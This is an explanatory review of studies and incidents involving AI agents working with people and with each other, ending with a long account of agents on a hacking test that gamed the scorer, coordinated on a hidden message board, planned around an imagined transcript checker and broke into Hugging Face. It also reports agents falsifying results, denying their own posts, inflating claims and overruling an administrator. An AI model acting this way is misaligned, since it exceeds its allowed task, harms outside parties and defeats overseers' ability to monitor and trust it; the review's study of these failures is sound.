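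Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results, as it was for teams of agents. But the papers weren't designed to test this, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, and because review takes time, many of the results come from models well behind the best ones now. Measurement error is also a reason to expect a slightly negative figure. When an experiment uses the higher of two measured scores as its baseline, that baseline tends to be a little too high.

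Involving a person can be worthwhile even if it lowers the average score, for example when the law requires a human decision or the AI might pursue the wrong goal. In such cases, the comparison with people alone is more useful.

In a field experiment, Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) randomly paired more than 2,000 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. Pairs that included an agent wrote better text, while pairs of people produced better images. The experiment compared only these two kinds of pair, so it doesn't show whether an agent alone would have done better.

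Advice on setting up such teams is more tentative. Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, derived 24 guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers. For example, an agent should tell its teammate what it can and can't do, and organisations should regularly audit their teams. Ten more experts thought the guidelines could help prevent problems, but their opinions don't show how teams that follow the guidelines perform.

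### When the user holds some of the tools

A support agent often can't fix a problem itself. If a customer's phone has no signal, the agent can check the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with another language model playing the customer. The agent has 13 tools for looking up and changing accounts, and the simulated customer has 30 for checking and changing settings on a simulated phone. The agent succeeds only if the phone works at the end.

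The researchers ran the 114 telephone tasks in a normal version, where the agent had to question and guide the customer, and a solo version, where it received a written summary of the problem and controlled every tool itself. Having to work through a customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points, to 34%, and o4-mini's by 25 points, to 42%. The solo agent also had a neater description of the problem, so the drop reflects the effects of having to gather information as well as give instructions.

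Both models also did much worse on long tasks, even when working alone. When a customer was involved, they almost always failed if a solution required more than seven actions. A customer described as a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming was harder to help than one described as an office administrator who used her phone every day. Agents did no better when the researchers didn't describe the customer.

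These scores are from June 2025, and newer models have nearly solved the telephone tasks. OpenAI reported a 98.7% success rate for GPT-5.2 at its release in December 2025, so on this benchmark, having to guide a customer can now lower the best models' scores by no more than a point or two. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't fully model how an expert has to work out what a novice misunderstands. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a model can help real customers who press the wrong button and report that they pressed the right one.

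### One agent, several people

An AI assistant in an office may take instructions from several people who disagree. Earlier comparisons found that one agent serving everyone usually did better than a separate agent for each user. Serving everyone is still difficult, partly because developers train models on conversations with one user. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called Muses-Bench to test how well 26 models serve several users.

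*Org-Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark of nearly 1,200 scenarios, each with 2 to 20 users, covering three kinds of task. In the first, the agent has to choose between conflicting instructions and carry out the ones it accepts. For example, a chief executive may want to halt a project that an engineer wants to continue. In the second, the agent guards confidential information, such as a salary database, while people without permission try to talk it into revealing the contents. In the third, it arranges a meeting among people who may not mention all their constraints at first.

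The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models. "Privacy" measures how well the agent withheld information from people without permission, and "service" measures how well it helped people with permission.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Service | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
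| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept nearly every secret, but partly by turning away people who were entitled to the information. Some models that began well gave in over time. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, a decline that a single-question test would have missed.

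Models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example, fell from 94.2 to 86.8. An additional experiment with four older models makes it less clear that the disagreement itself caused the drop. Yang and colleagues turned each highest-ranking user's request into a separate task with no other users. The two weaker models improved by 6 and 11 points, but GPT-5.2's score hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 7. The stronger models may have scored lower when users disagreed because the requests in those scenarios were harder to carry out.

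When models guarded secrets, the presence of other people had opposite effects on different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20 points over a conversation with several users, but by only 7 when the same attacker was the only user. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when other users were present, but leaked information in 32% of conversations with the attacker alone. All four models served authorised users better when nobody else was present.

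The clearest result comes from scheduling meetings. When a single organiser spoke for all the participants, and their calendars stayed the same, the success rate rose by 15 to 32 points for every model, whether or not all the constraints were available from the start. Most of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of several people rather than from finding a time that suited them.

A developer can take some of these decisions away from the model. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) put a separate layer of software around the model to enforce who may see what. In tests with four models, this layer protected private information against every attack in the benchmark. It also raised the service score by 28 to 39 points on the scale used above, and instruction-following accuracy by up to 48.9 points. But such software needs a correct list of permissions, which a company may not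 have. Yang and colleagues caution against using seniority as a substitute, since an agent that always sides with the boss would reinforce existing inequalities of power.

### People who write an agent's instructions

A person can also shape an interaction in advance by writing instructions for an agent that then acts alone. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which people from many countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which bargained with each other in a very large number of matches. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often, and more dominant agents tended to claim a larger share of the value. Both patterns also appear in negotiations between people.

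Some entrants used methods that work only on machines, such as messages designed to make the other agent reveal its position or follow new instructions. Entrants chose their own styles, so those who chose a warm style may also have written better instructions in other respects. Still, the tournament illustrates that an agent's behaviour toward others depends on its principal as well as its underlying model.

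### What simulated users can show

Most recent tests of agents with users simulate the user with a language model or a small neural network, which is cheap and can repeat the same conversation with one thing changed. For example, Yang and colleagues could remove the other simulated people from a conversation and keep the attacker, which would be difficult with volunteers. Simulated users are also necessary for training. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant, for example, needed far more practice than people could have given it.

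How well a simulation represents people depends on how researchers build it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several simulated builders with human ones. The table gives the average share of a house that each had completed when building alone.

| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Program trained only to earn points | 82% | 100% |
| Network trained to imitate people | 9% | 41% |
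| Imitation combined with planning | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% |

The first program was also very poor at predicting what people would do next. The imitating network predicted individual moves best, but its small errors added up, so it built too slowly. The combination predicted moves slightly less well but came much closer to people's overall speed. Similarly, Milli and Dragan found that predicting a person's actions more accurately doesn't always help a robot infer what the person wants.

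Simulated users make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read through conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in 47% of those about airline bookings and 40% of those about shopping. The errors made the agent's task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the shopping ones. In the telephone tasks, the simulated phone limited what the customer could do and report. This reduced the share of conversations with errors to 16%, and the share with errors that made the task impossible to 6%, based on 50 conversations.

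Absolute scores can depend on which model plays the user. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model for the user, the same agents' success at arranging meetings fell by between 3 and 28 points, but their privacy scores didn't change significantly. The researchers also asked people to rate 60 of the scenarios, and most found them plausible. But even in a plausible scenario, a simulated colleague may not behave as a real one would.

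Simulated users, like the Hanabi bots trained on human games, can fail to reproduce how people react to an AI partner. A simulated customer doesn't get bored, hang up or remember last week's bad advice unless a developer thinks to include that behavior.

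## What logs and incidents show about interacting agents

The designer of an experiment decides what the agents can do and whom they can talk to. Logs, sales data and incident reports also cover unplanned situations, and the consequences can be real, such as goods changing hands or damage to an outside company. But these records usually lack a comparison group. If agents talked to each other and then misbehaved, the log doesn't show what the same agents would have done without a way to talk. Investigators also depend on whoever holds the data, and may see only part of it.

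### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known classification of failures in agents' logs. Its latest version covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, software kits for building teams of agents with roles such as programmer and tester. The agents were working on test tasks, not for customers. The table gives each type's share of all failures.

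| Category | Share | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation's history (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.35% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
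| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

These shares changed as the collection grew. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes shares of about 42%, 37% and 21% for the three categories, from an earlier version based on just over 200 runs.

Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But this test covered only 15 runs, and an automated judge based on OpenAI's o1 model assigned most of the labels in the full collection.

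Only two of the 14 failure types, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information from another agent, clearly need a second agent, and together they make up 2.75% of the failures. A single agent can also repeat a step, stop too early or act against its own reasoning, yet this last type makes up two fifths of the failures classed as inter-agent misalignment.

Interaction may still have caused far more than 2.75% of the failures. A programmer agent might repeat a step because a tester agent sent it a confusing report, and the label would record only the repetition. To measure what working as a team added, the researchers would have to label a single agent's failures on the same tasks. The causes of failure also depend on the setup. In the failed runs by coding pairs that Khatua and colleagues read, the most common cause was an agent that didn't plan around its partner's work. The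 MAST runs also used old models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may be less likely to repeat themselves or miss when they should stop.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that depend more directly on having separate agents. They recorded more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different principal and had files that the others couldn't open. The lead agent had a directory of the others, but often contacted nobody unless its instructions named the agent that held a missing document. In one antitrust case, the lead said that an expert's report had not been provided, although an agent it had never contacted had it.

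No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One agent wrongly reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, when it could have used another tool. When a claim like this went unchallenged, the whole group accepted it and stopped trying. Private files made some claims impossible to check from outside, but agents also failed to act on contradictions they had noticed.

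Shekkizhar and colleagues staged these scenarios to expose such failures, so the runs aren't evidence of how often businesses encounter them. But the runs do show that logging only the final result is not enough, because an agent can leak its principal's secrets while writing a correct document.

### A year in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several companies share a group chat, email and documents, and anyone can watch them. By mid-2026 it had grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day. The research group AI Digest gives the agents a new goal every one to three weeks, such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty. The writer Christine Kozobarich describes observing the project from outside in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

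In the poverty project, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded it as evidence that their website was useful and inflated the claim each time they repeated it. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

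The agents' memory helps explain how this could happen. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it shortens the file when it gets too long. This process tends to keep a conclusion but drop the doubts about it. An agent working alone could also overstate a claim this way, but in a group, other agents can copy the claim into their own records and build on it.

Some of the failures did require more than one agent. In one game, each agent secretly rolled a die every morning, and any agent that rolled a one had to sabotage the day's work without being caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it had rolled a one, then denied posting this. Another agent showed the message with its timestamp, but Sonnet kept denying it. The others began to doubt the record, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified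 information.

The group could also overrule people. The agents voted out a colleague whose software had failed, and kept to their decision even after an administrator confirmed the fault was real. One of them later recorded that the colleague had "falsely" blamed the platform.

Kozobarich picked these cases from more than a year of activity, so they don't show how often such things happen. The agents and their goals also kept changing, which makes it hard to tell whether newer models do better. The Village is most useful for finding problems that last beyond a single task, such as a false claim that agents keep picking up from their own notes.

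### Trading real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had real stakes and, unusually, a comparison group. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade. The agents bargained without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

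Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People completed about two more deals on average when Opus represented them. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

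People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. A person who had seen only one market could not have detected the disadvantage, because it appears only when a different agent sells the same goods again.

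Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for in their interviews. In Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiating tournament, by contrast, more dominant agents tended to claim a larger share. But most of the employees in Anthropic's project were trading small items with colleagues, and all the agents were Claude models, so there was less to gain from hard bargaining than there might be between strangers. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had, but the project didn't test how people would have bargained for themselves, so it can't show whether the agents did better than their owners would have.

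### Petrol stations that price by software

Sellers used pricing programs long before they used language models. The two booksellers' programs on Amazon are a single case, but German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public database, so economists can compare thousands of stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020) to find out whether pricing software weakens competition.

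The economists first had to work out which stations used pricing software. Such software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there was no public list of buyers. They therefore looked for sudden, lasting changes in how many times a day each station changed its price, how large those price changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these three measures shifted at about the same time, they counted the station as having adopted the software.

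Where two stations competed, profit margins rose by about 28% when both adopted the pricing software, but didn't change when only one did. There was no such rise at stations without a local competitor, which counts against the idea that the software simply helped every owner set better prices. Margins took about a year to start rising, as they might if the programs were gradually learning that price cuts didn't increase profits.

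A station might buy software because its market is already changing, in which case the change could explain the higher margins. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted the software, since a decision at the brand's headquarters depends less on conditions on one street. Their evidence is still indirect, because they may have misclassified some stations and couldn't examine the programs to see whether they punished price cuts or only matched a rival's prices quickly. But it suggests that the high prices in laboratory pricing games can also occur in real markets.

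### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest recorded case of unplanned coordination between AI agents happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to spend six days examining the records at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main independent account.

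OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task and began looking for a way to cheat. Some found a place where they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used this message board between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

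About 95% of the agents used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. They mainly hoped to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers they needed. But after reading a paper about the test, they believed that a checker would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't used such a checker, so much of their joint effort went into a problem that didn't exist. An agent could test the belief only by submitting its answer, which normally ended its run before it could tell the others what had happened.

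The agents assigned work to each other, although no person had given them roles in a group. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. The agents also developed rules for claiming ownership of shared resources, asking others to wait and vetoing plans. One agent announced that it would replace a missing file owned by another, waited for objections and then went ahead. When the owner returned, it thanked the agent. The rules didn't always work, as when another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and took the silence as consent.

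Many of these habits came from agents that were nearly identical. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without either copying the other. Agents also often understood messages that seemed too short for a newcomer to understand. METR suggests that they shared an implicit context because they were running the same or similar models on similar tasks. In experiments, this similarity helps copies of a model settle on a convention. Here, it also meant that hundreds of agents were looking for the same way out.

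Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help the group. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that could end their run, and others pressed them to go through with it. METR saw no sign of free-riding. But no agent tried to warn a person about the hacking. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Among their reasons for not doing it were that reporting wasn't their task and that they saw no way to reach anyone.

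### How much the agents influenced each other

The timing suggests that peers influenced whether agents joined the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a working way in, and over 90% took part soon afterward. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined quickly. Several knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

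Peers can influence an agent in several ways, though, and persuasion may not have been the most important. METR had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list each agent's reason or reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
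| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them therefore expected the attack to help with something they already wanted. The board gave them the opportunity, and it also gave a minority an assignment or made them want to help. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

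Peers could also hold an agent back. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan. A different agent recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. But such restraint was rare, and the agent that vetoed the email was using a system it had no right to use.

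In his analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that acting in a group made the individual agents' misbehaviour worse. He thinks agents took their peers' example as a reason to continue, so the behaviour spread, and that shared discoveries let them do things they might not have managed alone. He also warns that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a situation, other copies are likely to do the same. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

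Anderson acknowledges that nobody yet knows how strongly the behaviour spread. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade. The board's history supports this caution. Agents had been leaving each other messages in June, and OpenAI erased the messages on July 6 when it replaced the system that held them. By July 8, newly started agents had set up message boards again. If the erasure was complete, as OpenAI says, the new agents didn't learn the habit from the earlier messages, and the same kind of model in the same situation was enough to produce it.

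According to Anderson, OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work as subagents. That would explain why a quarter of the 100 joiners cited an assignment. But unlike a subagent's parent, the agents on the board had no authority over each other, and anyone who could write to the board could issue an order. METR didn't investigate the role of training because it had agreed with OpenAI not to.

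The evidence is weaker for Anderson's prediction that groups of rogue agents will tend to develop more ambitious goals than their members had at first. He argues that ambitious agents have more reason to recruit others and that the most persistent groups will survive attempts to remove them. In this case the goal stayed modest. The agents attacked a company to pass a test, and the coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once its search there found nothing useful.

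He finds a similar tendency to coordinate in another company's model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and had used accounts that other agents created. In an earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group divided a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude subagents. The hackers designed this coordination, and it worked because no subagent saw enough of the plan to refuse.

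The record of the Hugging Face attack is unusually detailed, but it has several gaps:

- It covers only June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and breaking into more of its own systems after July 13.
- About 7% of the transcripts contain results that agents had falsified. All the cases that METR found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful forgery would be harder to find.
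- The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the removals weren't important to its conclusions.

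METR also couldn't question the internal model that most of the agents used, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry should cover, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

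OpenAI may already have the most useful missing evidence, the transcripts of agents that never found the board. METR received transcripts only from agents that had reached it, a small fraction of those that OpenAI started. Some of the others must also have had impossible tasks. If many of them also attacked outside systems on their own, the board mattered less than it seems. If hardly any did, even among those that had looked just as hard for a way to cheat, the case for peer influence would be much stronger.
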